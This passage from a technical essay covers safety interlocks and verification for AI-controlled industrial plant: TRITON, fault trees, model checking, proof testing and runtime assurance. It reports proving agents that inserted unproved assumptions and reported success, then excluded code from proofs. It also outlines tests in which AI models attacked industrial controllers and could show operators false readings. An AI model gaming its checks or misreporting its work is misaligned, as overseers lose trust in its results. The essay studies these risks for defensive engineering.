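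The open lock mattered because intruders could reach the safety system. They had been in the company's business network for at least a year before they reached it, and they eventually took over an engineering workstation that could program it. Jeffries and colleagues found that the plant had not properly separated its safety network. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* also reported that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against best practice.

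The plant shut down because of an error in the intruders' software. The altered code failed a validation check inside the controllers, which went to their safe state and halted the process. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* treats this as a success for the safety system, and the fail-safe design did work. But a better-made change might have let the plant keep running in a dangerous condition, and Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have confirmed in test environments that this is possible.

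Even after the shutdown, the plant's support staff thought the failures were a technical fault. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, first heard about "mechanical issues". When his team arrived a couple of weeks later, managers had already restarted the plant, and the intruders' tools were still on the workstation.

TRITON showed that an attacker can reach a safety system even when it is a separate device. The controllers had their own processors and certificates but were still connected to the rest of the company's computers. Dragos observed that safety systems are isolated in theory, but that, for convenience, companies often connect them more than is ideal, sometimes without the operators' knowledge. Sharing a network with the control system saves wiring and puts both systems on one screen, but it also gives an intruder on the control network a route to the safety trip.

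Dragos added that a security breach need not become a safety breach as long as the system fails safe. It judged a shutdown much easier to cause than physical damage, because causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the process. An AI controller weakens this reassurance, because anyone who takes it over also gains much of that knowledge. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told Fox Business, in *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, that the logical next step would be to attack the control and safety systems together. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* points out that if both systems follow an intruder's program, the expected shutdown does not happen.

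One remedy is to use a safeguard that has no program to change. Jeffries and colleagues recommend relay-based logic, along with physical barriers such as pressure relief valves and dikes to contain a spill. On the petrol tank, a float switch could trip a relay that cuts the current to the inlet valve. To defeat it, an intruder would have to go to the tank with a tool.

### AI agents against industrial equipment

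The intruders in Saudi Arabia needed expertise and patience. Several groups tested in 2026 how much of that AI models can now supply.

The American contractor Booz Allen built an imitation factory in its Virginia laboratory, cut off from outside networks, and had frontier AI models attack it. The factory contained hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a working plant. The models received the boundaries of the networks but no engineering documents. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they achieved all eight objectives, the last of which was to take over the arm and move it. One run went from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a single gateway gave the model access to fourteen devices, including every programmable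 controller it had found, and the model recognised that it could command them while showing operators false readings.

Some defences slowed the models, but the models often found another route. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and an equipment setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. Booz Allen designed the factory and chose the objectives, so eight out of eight is not a success rate for real plants. The models also relied mostly on ordinary functions and on default passwords that a careful operator would have changed. The rules required them to wait for human approval before anything moved, so the test measured access more than unsupervised physical harm.

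The security company Forescout tested Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on the narrower task of adapting a working attack on one model of programmable logic controller to a similar model. Attackers had recently targeted this class of device at American water utilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could crash the controller but not control it. With Claude Opus 4.6 and frequent help from Forescout's researchers, the attack worked after eight hours, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The final stage cost more than $500 in model usage fees. When Claude tried to extend the attack, it ruined the controller. Forescout concluded that the difficulty and cost made easier attacks more attractive for now, although ruining a controller at a waterworks can itself be serious.

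Frenos, another security company, tested only planning. It gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans in 2,520 attempts. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models Frenos placed at the frontier succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others in that group succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the figures don't show how many would work, but Frenos used a simple setup and thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

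Easier attacks already succeed. Attacks in July 2026 targeted more than 100 internet-exposed American water systems, according to CISA (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that intruders changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their equipment. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods.

### Checking the security controls

A network diagram is poor evidence that a safety trip is out of reach. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that hundreds of American water controllers are open to the internet, and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. Each control therefore needs to be tested, though no test covers everything.

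| Control | Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Trace cables and try to reach the trip from every other network | The test found no route that day | That nobody will connect a laptop or modem tomorrow |
| One-way link | Try to send data backwards | This link carries no commands to the trip | That there is no other link |
| Hardware write protection | Try to load a harmless change with the key on "run" | The controller refuses changes while locked | That staff keep it locked |
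| Comparison of running logic with the approved copy | Compare the program in the controller with a copy stored offline | The two match, if the controller's report is accurate | That the approved program is safe |
| Bypass logs and timers | Start a bypass and check the record, alarm and time limit | The system records bypasses that go through it | That no wire or lever defeats the trip outside it |
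| Adversarial testing | Have a skilled team try to defeat the trip | How this team fared, and any route it found | That no route exists |

Dragos describes several ways to separate the networks, each stricter than the last. A firewall can let the control system read the trip's data but not write to it. The firewall is itself software, though, and a flaw in it could reopen the route. A data diode enforces the same restriction in hardware. Typically, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. Through a diode, the AI could read the trip's level sensor to check its own gauge, with no way to change the trip. Separating the networks completely is stricter still, but the AI would lose that check. None of these arrangements stops software that somebody carries in. Jeffries and colleagues note that the Stuxnet worm crossed such gaps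 on removable drives, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to keep any laptop that has used another network off the safety network unless they clean it first.

The Canadian agency also recommends removing and securing the Triconex key, and triggering an alarm whenever the key is in the program position. The Saudi plant shows why the alarm alone is not enough. It would be better to also send the alarm to someone outside the shift and keep it active until a person turns the key back.

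The investigators in Saudi Arabia could not read the programs back from the controllers, so they had the engineering software compare its own copy with what the controllers were running. They found discrepancies in the inputs and outputs, which were good evidence of a change. A match would have been weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because the intruders had used a workstation that held the reference copy and could have altered that copy too. The comparison also relies on the controller's internal software, which TRITON could modify. A plant should therefore keep its reference copy offline and still test the interlock by raising the level and watching the valve close.

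If a bypass timer restores the trip without warning, the valve may move while a technician is working on it. It is safer for the timer to sound an alarm first, and for any extension to require a new approval. The record of the bypass should be kept where neither the AI nor the shift crew can edit it.

Adversarial testing comes closest to measuring an intruder's chances. If a team makes n comparable, independent attempts and all fail, its true success rate is probably below about 3/n, so 30 failures would put it below 10%. But the figure applies only to that team, with its skills and budget. Going by Frenos's results, a tester using the best American open-weight model would have seen about one success in twenty, compared with eighteen for the strongest models. Testing can also do damage, since industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic. Testing on a replica avoids this. In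 Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at an American national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they could have by hand. But a simulation will not include a modem that nobody knows about, so somebody still needs to trace the cables at the plant itself.

### When a security response creates the hazard

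Security and safety engineers can want opposite things from the same device. Dragos noted that many safety controllers had built-in accounts that owners could not remove, because staff might need access in an emergency. Intruders could also use those accounts, and Schneider removed them from newer models. The conflict is greater when software decides how to respond to an intrusion.

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to defend a small emulated plant with two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It can then do nothing, or reset one of three supervisory computers, one of the tank processes, or all of them together. A reset reboots the target and changes its credentials and address, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt operation. The best version performed almost as well as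 an agent with full knowledge of the intrusion. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that a built-in model of the attacker's behavior helped it do so.

Le and Stadler assign a penalty of 10 to each time step in which an intruder has corrupted a tank process, and a penalty of 3 to resetting that process. Their agents learn from these penalties when to act. A simpler rule, which they use for comparison, resets a process when 10 times the probability of corruption exceeds 3, which happens when the probability is above 30%. If an accurate estimate puts the probability at 31%, the reset interrupts a healthy process 69% of the time.

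That may be reasonable for water tanks. Suppose the process is instead a chemical reaction that needs constant cooling, and a reset stops the coolant. If engineers set the penalty for a reset at 8, the rule triggers one only when confidence in an attack reaches 80%. If they set it above 10, the rule never triggers a reset, even when an attack is certain. Choosing the penalty is a safety decision. One fixed number is unlikely to be right, because interrupting an idle vessel does little harm, while interrupting it mid-reaction could start the accident the agent is there to prevent.

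On the petrol tank, resetting the AI's computer during filling might leave the control valve open. At two centimetres a minute, the level takes 25 minutes to rise from 14.2 metres to the trip, which gives the computer time to recover. But if the agent can also reset the trip, the inlet valve may slam shut and send a pressure surge up the pipeline, or it may stay open with nothing to close it. If false alarms make the agent reset the controller ten times a year, and one of those resets ends with petrol reaching the trip, they add one demand a year on the trip. That alone would be enough for an overflow about once in 230 years. An intruder might also be able to make the agent stop the process without reaching the controller, by sending traffic that looks like an attack.

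Le and Stadler have left operational safety for future work. In the meantime, a depot could treat such an agent as another unverified controller and put an interlock around it. The agent could cut the link to the business network and restart supervisory computers on its own. It could restart the tank's controller only while a hard-wired contact on the inlet valve showed that the valve was shut, and it would have no connection to the trip. Sometimes this would leave an intruder in the controller until the delivery finished or an operator stopped it, but the trip would still guard against an overflow.

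## Proving and testing the interlock itself

The third premise of the independent-safeguard argument is that the safeguard's logic captures the hazard and that the device works. If either part is false, an interlock can fail to prevent the accident, even with its own sensor and a locked cabinet. Engineers check both parts step by step, from the accident they want to prevent to the valve on the pipe.

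| Link | Question on the tank | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to specification | Would the required behaviour prevent an overflow? | Fault trees, STPA |
| Specification to logic | Does the program meet the requirement every time it runs? | Model checking |
| Logic to hardware | Does the device reach a safe state when a wire breaks? | Fault injection |
| Hardware to installed device | Does this valve still shut off this pipe? | Proof tests |

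Each method takes the earlier links for granted, so a mistake in the hazard analysis can survive all the later checks.

### Finding the hazards

To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, works backwards to its possible causes, and joins them with gates. An AND gate requires all the causes below it, and an OR gate requires only one.

For the tank, the top event is petrol at the overfill level with more still coming in. An AND gate below it joins two branches: the level reaches the trip point, and the trip fails to stop the flow. The first happens if the AI misjudges a delivery, its gauge sticks or the control valve jams open. The second happens if the upper sensor, the logic unit or the inlet valve fails, or if someone has left the trip on bypass. Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event, such as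 a stuck gauge together with a stuck upper sensor.

If a cut set has only one member, a single event can defeat the protection. The neighbouring tank's transfer line creates such a cut set because it joins downstream of the inlet valve. Suppose the AI leaves the line open and overfills the tank once in 50 years. With one demand a year, trip failures already cause an overflow about once in 230 years. Together, the two routes cause an overflow about once in 41 years, and a more reliable trip would hardly change that.

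The tree yields a frequency, but it contains only the causes the analyst thought of, and analysts tend to think of broken parts. Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for accidents in which nothing has broken. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed it. The analyst draws the plant as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each can give and the information each receives. For every command, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Here are the answers for the trip's command to close the inlet valve.

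| Unsafe control action | On the tank | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Petrol reaches 14.7 m and the valve stays open | Command the valve shut whenever the upper sensor reads high |
| Given in a harmful way | The valve slams shut and sends a surge up the pipeline | Limit the closing speed |
| Given too late | The logic waits for ripples to settle | Close the valve within one minute |
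| Stopped too soon | A ripple uncovers the sensor and the valve reopens while the AI is still filling | Keep the valve shut until an operator resets the trip |

The analyst also goes through the AI's commands. An AI told to complete its deliveries may find the inlet valve shut and open the transfer line instead. The tank then overflows even though the sensor, the trip and both valves work correctly. The trip must therefore shut the transfer line too.

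STPA gives no probabilities, and an analyst who leaves the transfer line off the diagram will not find its hazards. The two methods complement each other, since the fault tree can show which routes found by STPA deserve the most money. Language models can suggest further entries for both. Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots* describes tools that use generative AI to identify hazards and derive safety requirements from them, but calls human expertise "indispensable".

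### Model checking the trip

The trip's logic will usually run on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that repeats the same short program indefinitely. In each cycle, called a scan, the controller copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program on that frozen copy, and sends the results to the valves and motors (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+*). One scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

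The tank's trip has two inputs. HIGH is true when the upper sensor detects petrol, and RESET is true while an operator holds down the reset button. TRIPPED is a memory that lasts from one scan to the next and starts out false. OPEN is the command that holds the inlet valve open. A programmer might write:

```
IF TRIPPED THEN
    IF RESET THEN TRIPPED := FALSE; END_IF;
ELSIF HIGH THEN
    TRIPPED := TRUE;
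END_IF;
OPEN := NOT TRIPPED;
```

This program contains a fault, although it looks reasonable. It waits for a reset if the trip has acted, and otherwise watches the sensor.

A model checker is a program that searches every possible behaviour of another program for one that breaks a stated property. The first property here is that, at the end of every scan, the valve command is off if the sensor reads high. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, expresses this as

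G (HIGH → ¬OPEN)

where G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

The checker starts with TRIPPED false and tries all four combinations of HIGH and RESET. None breaks the property, but two make TRIPPED true, a state the checker has not yet examined. It tries the same four combinations from there. One opens the valve while the sensor reads high, so the checker stops and returns the steps that led to this violation, called a counterexample. The third row below shows what happens after the counterexample ends.

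| Scan | HIGH | RESET | TRIPPED at start | TRIPPED at end | OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | true | true | true | false | **true** |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | false |

In the first scan, petrol reaches the sensor and the trip acts. In the second, an operator presses the reset button too early. The program clears TRIPPED and, because of the ELSIF, does not check the sensor again until the next scan. While the button stays down, the valve receives an open command on every other scan, and a slow valve may be left partly open. If the depot had connected RESET to the AI to let it restart deliveries by itself, the AI could keep this going indefinitely.

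An ordinary test could easily miss this fault, because a technician who checks the output at the wrong moment sees a closed command. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, using 157 faulty controller programs written by language models. Checking the outputs only at the end of each run missed 98 of them. Adding a check at every fifth scan still missed 34.

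Changing the second line to IF RESET AND NOT HIGH fixes the fault. When rerun, the checker finds no violation in any of the eight combinations of one memory bit and two inputs. No other combinations exist, so this proves that no violation can occur, however many scans run.

One property is not enough, however. The single line OPEN := NOT HIGH also satisfies it, and that program would reopen the valve at every ripple. The last row of the STPA table supplies what is missing: a closed valve stays closed until somebody presses reset. In temporal logic, with X for "at the next step", this is

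G (¬OPEN → X (¬OPEN ∨ RESET))

where ∨ means "or". The repaired program satisfies both properties. So does a program that never opens the valve at all, which is safe but useless, so the depot would add a third property requiring the valve to open after a valid reset.

Real programs have too many states to list. The usual solution is to translate the program and the property into a logical formula and have a solver search for values that violate the property. Dantas and colleagues point out that one such query can cover all 65,536 values of a 16-bit counter. Many tools, however, check only a fixed number of scans. If the tank's trip ignored readings that lasted less than ten seconds, a check of 50 scans at 100 milliseconds each would cover only five seconds and end before the trip could act.

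K-induction removes the limit. The checker shows that nothing goes wrong in the first k scans, and that k good scans in a row are always followed by another good one. For the repaired trip, k = 1 is enough. In eight runs on small programs, Dantas and colleagues found that their k-induction tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster on programs with timers than an older method of proving properties for all scans.

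### Proofs on working systems

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a model checker called PLCverif for its industrial controllers. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022) report in *PLCverif* that CERN engineers began using it in 2019 and made it open source the following year. One early target was the interlock that protects people at CERN's SPS accelerator by stopping the beam if somebody opens a door and keeping the doors locked while the beam is on.

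*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of using the model checker PLCverif on an interlock program. One function decides whether every door and emergency handle in a zone is in a safe state. Its inputs and settings have about 2¹⁸⁴⁶ combinations, and PLCverif proved that it met its requirement for all 16 groups of doors in 41 seconds. For another function, which switches between beam and access modes, PLCverif found counterexamples within two and a half minutes. One resulted from a formula in the documentation that lacked a variable. Another exposed a fault in the program's conditions for releasing an access key, which the engineers fixed before the system entered service. Some other functions had so many states that the team reached the tool's limits.

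CERN later checked the whole access-control program of another laboratory, GSI in Germany. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes how three separate teams wrote the requirements, the program and the proofs. Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the document didn't fully specify it. For example, one rule would set an output and another would reset it, with no priority specified for when both applied. The tank's reset fault is the same kind of problem. A programmer who already knows the plant may guess the priority correctly, but a language model working from the document has less information.

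The GSI program also used ready-made blocks whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. The verifiers watched each block in a simulator, wrote their own version, and checked that it behaved the same way in the cases they had observed. The proof for the whole program therefore depends on how accurately their versions reproduce the original blocks.

The Paris metro has relied on proof for much longer. In the late 1980s, unsafe behaviour appeared during on-site tests of a train control system that had already completed validation, and experts used hand-written proofs to remove the faults. The operator, RATP, then required a technique called the B method for driverless line 14. Developers write a mathematical specification, refine it in stages until it becomes a program, and prove that each stage agrees with the one before. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports more than 110,000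 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of ordinary code. Later testing found no bugs, and none had appeared since the line opened in 1998. The trains' computers also encoded their data to detect hardware errors, which a proof about software does not cover.

RATP had paid to develop the tools, so it is hardly neutral. Its later experience is better evidence because it concerned other companies' software. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that the operator began proving finished programs itself in 2010, and that each time the proofs revealed unsafe bugs the supplier's validation had missed. Bonvoisin nevertheless judged that engineers had almost mastered the safety-critical software but were far from mastering the railway system as a whole.

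### Language models as controller programmers

Companies now use language models to write this kind of code. Chen and colleagues gave eight models 301 tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across several ways of prompting and repairing the code, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, the share that behaved correctly fell from 87% on tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer to 49% on those with more than 80.

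Feedback from tools helps models write correct programs. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compiles each program, runs it with simulated inputs and sends the errors back to the model. Every edit cancels the earlier test results, so the model can't pass a test and then change the code without retesting it. KUKA, the robot maker, uses the system and reported an average 45% reduction in development time on internal projects. On a benchmark of 117 single-function tasks, an average of 73% of programs passed across seven models, and 82% passed with GPT-5.5, the best of them. A pass required only 80% of the properties to hold, so a trip with five properties could pass while failing to close its valve.

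Before using that benchmark, human engineers audited the properties and found defects in 43 of the 117 tasks, including wrong constants, contradictions and properties that are true whatever the program does. The checker also gave no conclusive result for any of the 174 properties of programs with a standard delay timer, a common component in trips.

These results don't rule out AI-written code in an interlock. If a sound checker proves all the right properties of the trip's program, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, which saves repair time, but the depot's assurance comes from the proof. That assurance therefore depends on whether the properties are right, and the audit shows how often they can be wrong.

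### Testing the installed device

In a proof test, a technician triggers the trip and watches what happens, to reveal hidden faults. A thorough test on the tank raises real liquid to the upper sensor, with the flow running, and times the valve as it closes. Many tests are less thorough. Sending a false "high" signal into the logic unit checks the wiring and the program, but misses a float that has stuck to its guide. Closing the valve when no petrol is flowing does not show whether it can close against full pressure.

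Test coverage, C, is the share of hidden dangerous faults that the test reveals, weighted by how often they occur. The familiar λT/2 assumes that C is 100%. If it is lower, the remaining faults accumulate until somebody overhauls or replaces the device after a longer time L:

PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

The tank's single-channel trip has λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and an annual test. If the test finds 80% of hidden faults and the depot replaces the trip after ten years, the faults the test finds contribute 3.5 × 10⁻³ to the average probability of failure on demand, and the 20% it misses contribute 8.8 × 10⁻³, which is most of the total.

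| Period | Average PFD if the test finds everything | Average PFD if it finds 80% | Years between overflows in the 80% case, at one demand a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 |
| Year 5 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 11.4 × 10⁻³ | 88 |
| Year 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 20.1 × 10⁻³ | 50 |
| All ten years | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 12.3 × 10⁻³ | 82 |

The trip starts in the SIL 2 band and leaves it in the fifth year, although it passes every test. With one demand a year, the chance of at least one overflow in the ten years rises from about 4% to about 12%. Repeating the same test every month would lower the ten-year average only to 9.1 × 10⁻³, because every test would miss the same faults. One complete overhaul after five years would lower it to 7.9 × 10⁻³, even with annual tests.

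Partial tests are useful when a full one would interrupt work. In a partial-stroke test, the valve moves a short way and returns, so petrol keeps flowing. This shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it will close fully or seal. Suppose half of the trip's hidden faults are in the valve, and a monthly partial stroke finds 60% of those. Adding the partial stroke to a complete annual test then lowers the probability of failure on demand from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 3.2 × 10⁻³.

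Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the device responds. A technician might cut the sensor's wire, remove the power, freeze a reading or flip a bit in the controller's memory. If the sensor's circuit carries current while the level is normal, cutting the wire stops the current just as a high petrol level would, and the valve closes. A float held down by sludge is harder to detect because it gives the same signal as a half-empty tank. To catch that fault, the depot needs either a test that moves the float or a second sensor of a different kind. On a tank run by an AI, the team should also inject bad commands, such as a reset that never ends or an instruction to open every line at once.

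A team can also use injected faults to measure a test's coverage. If it plants 50 representative faults and the annual test reveals 40, the best estimate of coverage is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The trip's average probability of failure on demand over ten years would be 17 × 10⁻³ (SIL 1) at 67% coverage and 8.7 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) at 89%, so the experiment can't determine which level the trip meets. The result also depends on choosing faults that resemble those that really occur.

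### From the program to the petrol

The proof is about HIGH, which is a sensor reading, and OPEN, which is a signal on a wire. To conclude that the tank won't overflow, the depot needs at least three further assumptions: HIGH becomes true when petrol reaches 14.7 metres, the valve closes within a minute of losing the open command, and no petrol enters by any other route.

A false sensor reading violates the first assumption, a sticking valve violates the second, and the transfer line violates the third. In each case the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the real system. Proof tests and fault injection can provide evidence for the first two assumptions, but checking the third requires comparing the specification with the actual pipes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's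 proved properties are useful in practice only when they connect to the requirements of the whole system.

### When proofs become cheap

Proof used to take so much work that most industries did without it. A train control program described in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* required proofs of 23,000 statements. Software proved 83% of them automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of the remaining 3,900 or so. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to take over such work and bring formal verification into the mainstream.

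By mid-2026, AI agents were doing much of this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software, including encryption and secure messaging. A prover accepted 49,280 proof obligations across the collection, which also included one human-written component. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable work by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of a junior developer's time.

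Defects survived where the specification was wrong or missing. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof obligation passed because none covered the order of the fields, and the fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange data with an independently written one. In another case, an agent could not complete a proof, so it inserted instructions for the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, an agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. A depot using such agents should keep the properties and the prover's settings where the agents can't edit them, and list every assumption for a person to review.

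*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a specification matters, using 500 real software repairs. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of them unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification to prove its code against. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones typically constrained only part of the required behaviour, as the first property did for the tank. *AuXSpec* (2026) likewise treats writing specifications as the growing barrier, now that models are improving quickly at writing both code and proofs.

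AI can also help check specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate a formal specification into plain English, without giving it the original requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. Given only the tank's first property, the first model would write that the valve command is off whenever the sensor reads high. The second model should detect that the original requirement also mentions a reset. In tests, the method caught 94.5% of faulty specifications in one formal language and 88.4% in another. Ma and colleagues also made small changes to a correct program and checked that the proof then failed. If the proof still succeeds after someone deletes AND NOT HIGH from the trip's second line, the property is too weak.

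Both checks compare one description with another, so neither will reveal a transfer line missing from the written requirement. A model might still suggest the line from general knowledge of fuel depots, so it is worth asking one. But no automatic checker can confirm that the model's list of hazards is complete, the way a prover can confirm a proof.

So for interlock logic, easier proofs move the bottleneck to the specification, where CERN's engineers were already finding most of their discrepancies. Easier proofs are still a real gain, because it is now practical for a depot to prove its trip's program again after every change. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, observes that the ability to verify software has fallen far behind the speed at which AI writes it.

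The hardware can still fail even if the tank's program is perfect. If an annual test finds 80% of hidden faults, the trip fails on about one demand in 82. The depot has to stop a delivery, raise liquid to the sensor and watch the valve close to improve on that rate.

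## Runtime assurance: overriding an unverified controller in time

The fourth premise of the independent-safeguard argument is that the safeguard can bring the system to a safe state in time, whatever the AI does. The depot's large tank meets this premise because petrol rises only two centimetres a minute and the trip acts with 15 minutes to spare. A car, an aircraft or a fast chemical process may leave only seconds. In such cases engineers use runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides an unverified controller before the system leaves safe conditions.

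### Simplex and the recoverable set

Engineers call the standard design Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it, originally as a way to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the plant. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A monitor tracks the plant's state, and a switching rule determines when control passes to the backup and when it returns.

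The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, meaning the conditions from which the backup controller can still reach a safe state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the idea with a car heading for a wall. The car breaks no limit until it hits the wall, but at two feet away and 100 miles an hour it can no longer stop. If the brakes can reduce its speed by a metres per second every second, a car travelling at speed v is recoverable at distance d only while

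v²/2a ≤ d

A car travelling at 100 miles an hour and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 125 metres to stop. If a monitor waits until the car is closer than that to a wall, braking will come too late to prevent a crash. The monitor has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which the car can still stop in time, even though the car has not yet broken any limit.

At each check, the monitor works out whether the plant will still be in the recoverable set at the next check, whatever the AI does in between. The AI keeps control if it will, and otherwise the backup takes over. The proof is by induction, like the one for the trip's logic. The plant starts in a recoverable state, the AI can never take it out of the recoverable set, and the backup can keep the plant safe from any state in that set. The tank's high-level trip is a Simplex design whose backup only shuts the valve.

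The proof does not depend on how the AI works, so Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check after each update. This is the main attraction of the independent-safeguard argument. But they describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from the model behind it.

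### Setting the trip on a fast tank

Suppose the depot also has a small tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres, filling at 0.5 cubic metres a second. The level rises five centimetres a second, 150 times as fast as in the large tank. The inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, the monitor reads the level once a second, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. To be cautious, the engineer assumes the valve passes the full flow until it is completely shut.

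| What the trip has to allow for | One inlet open | Two inlets open |
|---|---|---|
| Rise during the 20 s the valve takes to close | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Rise during up to 1 s before the next reading | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| Sensor reading too low | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Distance needed below the overflow level | 1.15 m | 2.20 m |

With one inlet, the trip has to act 1.15 metres below the overflow level. The 30-centimetre gap that gives the large tank 15 minutes before it overflows would give this tank six seconds.

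Suppose the AI opens a second inlet of the same size to finish a delivery sooner. The trip shuts both inlets, so petrol can't bypass it as it did through the transfer line, but the tank still overflows. In the worst case, the level has 0.95 metres left to rise when the trip acts. It rises that far in 9.5 seconds, and the valves need 20 seconds to close. The sensor, the logic and both valves meet their specifications, but the design wrongly assumed that petrol never enters faster than 0.5 cubic metres a second. With a single inlet, the pipe itself limited the flow to that rate, so perhaps nobody wrote the assumption down.

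The depot could lower the trip point to 2.2 metres below the overflow level, but it would lose another 10.5 cubic metres of storage. It could also fit an interlock that stops both inlets from opening together. The monitor could instead calculate the trip point from the valve positions, which would preserve the storage but give engineers more logic to verify.

The change may also come from a different controller. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe this problem in telecommunications, where several AI controllers act on the same network. Each decision can be acceptable by itself, yet one controller can change the conditions under which another's decision was approved. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and monitoring for changes that break them. On the tank, a contact on the second valve could detect such a change.

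### Filtering commands instead of taking over

Switching takes all control away from the AI at once. A gentler method adjusts the AI's commands as the plant approaches a limit. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. They then allow only commands u that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here f describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes the effect of a command, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The inequality lets the plant approach the limit, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks, and at the limit h cannot decrease. If every state has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function. The filter sends the permitted command closest to the AI's, and a plant that starts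 inside the safe region stays there. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the form used here.

For the small tank with one inlet, let h be the distance in metres from the petrol to a limit set slightly below the overflow level. The inequality becomes

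inflow ≤ 10αh

With α at 0.05 per second, the AI can fill at the full 0.5 cubic metres a second until one metre remains, at half that rate with half a metre left, and at a tenth of it with 10 centimetres left. It can therefore use most of the space the trip would leave empty.

The valve must also be able to close as fast as the filter requires. If closing it cuts the flow evenly over 20 seconds, the flow can fall by at most 0.025 cubic metres a second every second, so the largest α the valve can keep up with from full flow is 0.05. An engineer who wants fast filling to continue until 25 centimetres remain might set α at 0.2. At that point, the filter needs the flow to fall four times as fast as the valve allows. No available command satisfies the inequality, and the tank overflows. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions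 in Linear Systems*, study such conflicts between safety limits and actuators. For plants with linear equations, they give tests that show in advance where a safe command exists.

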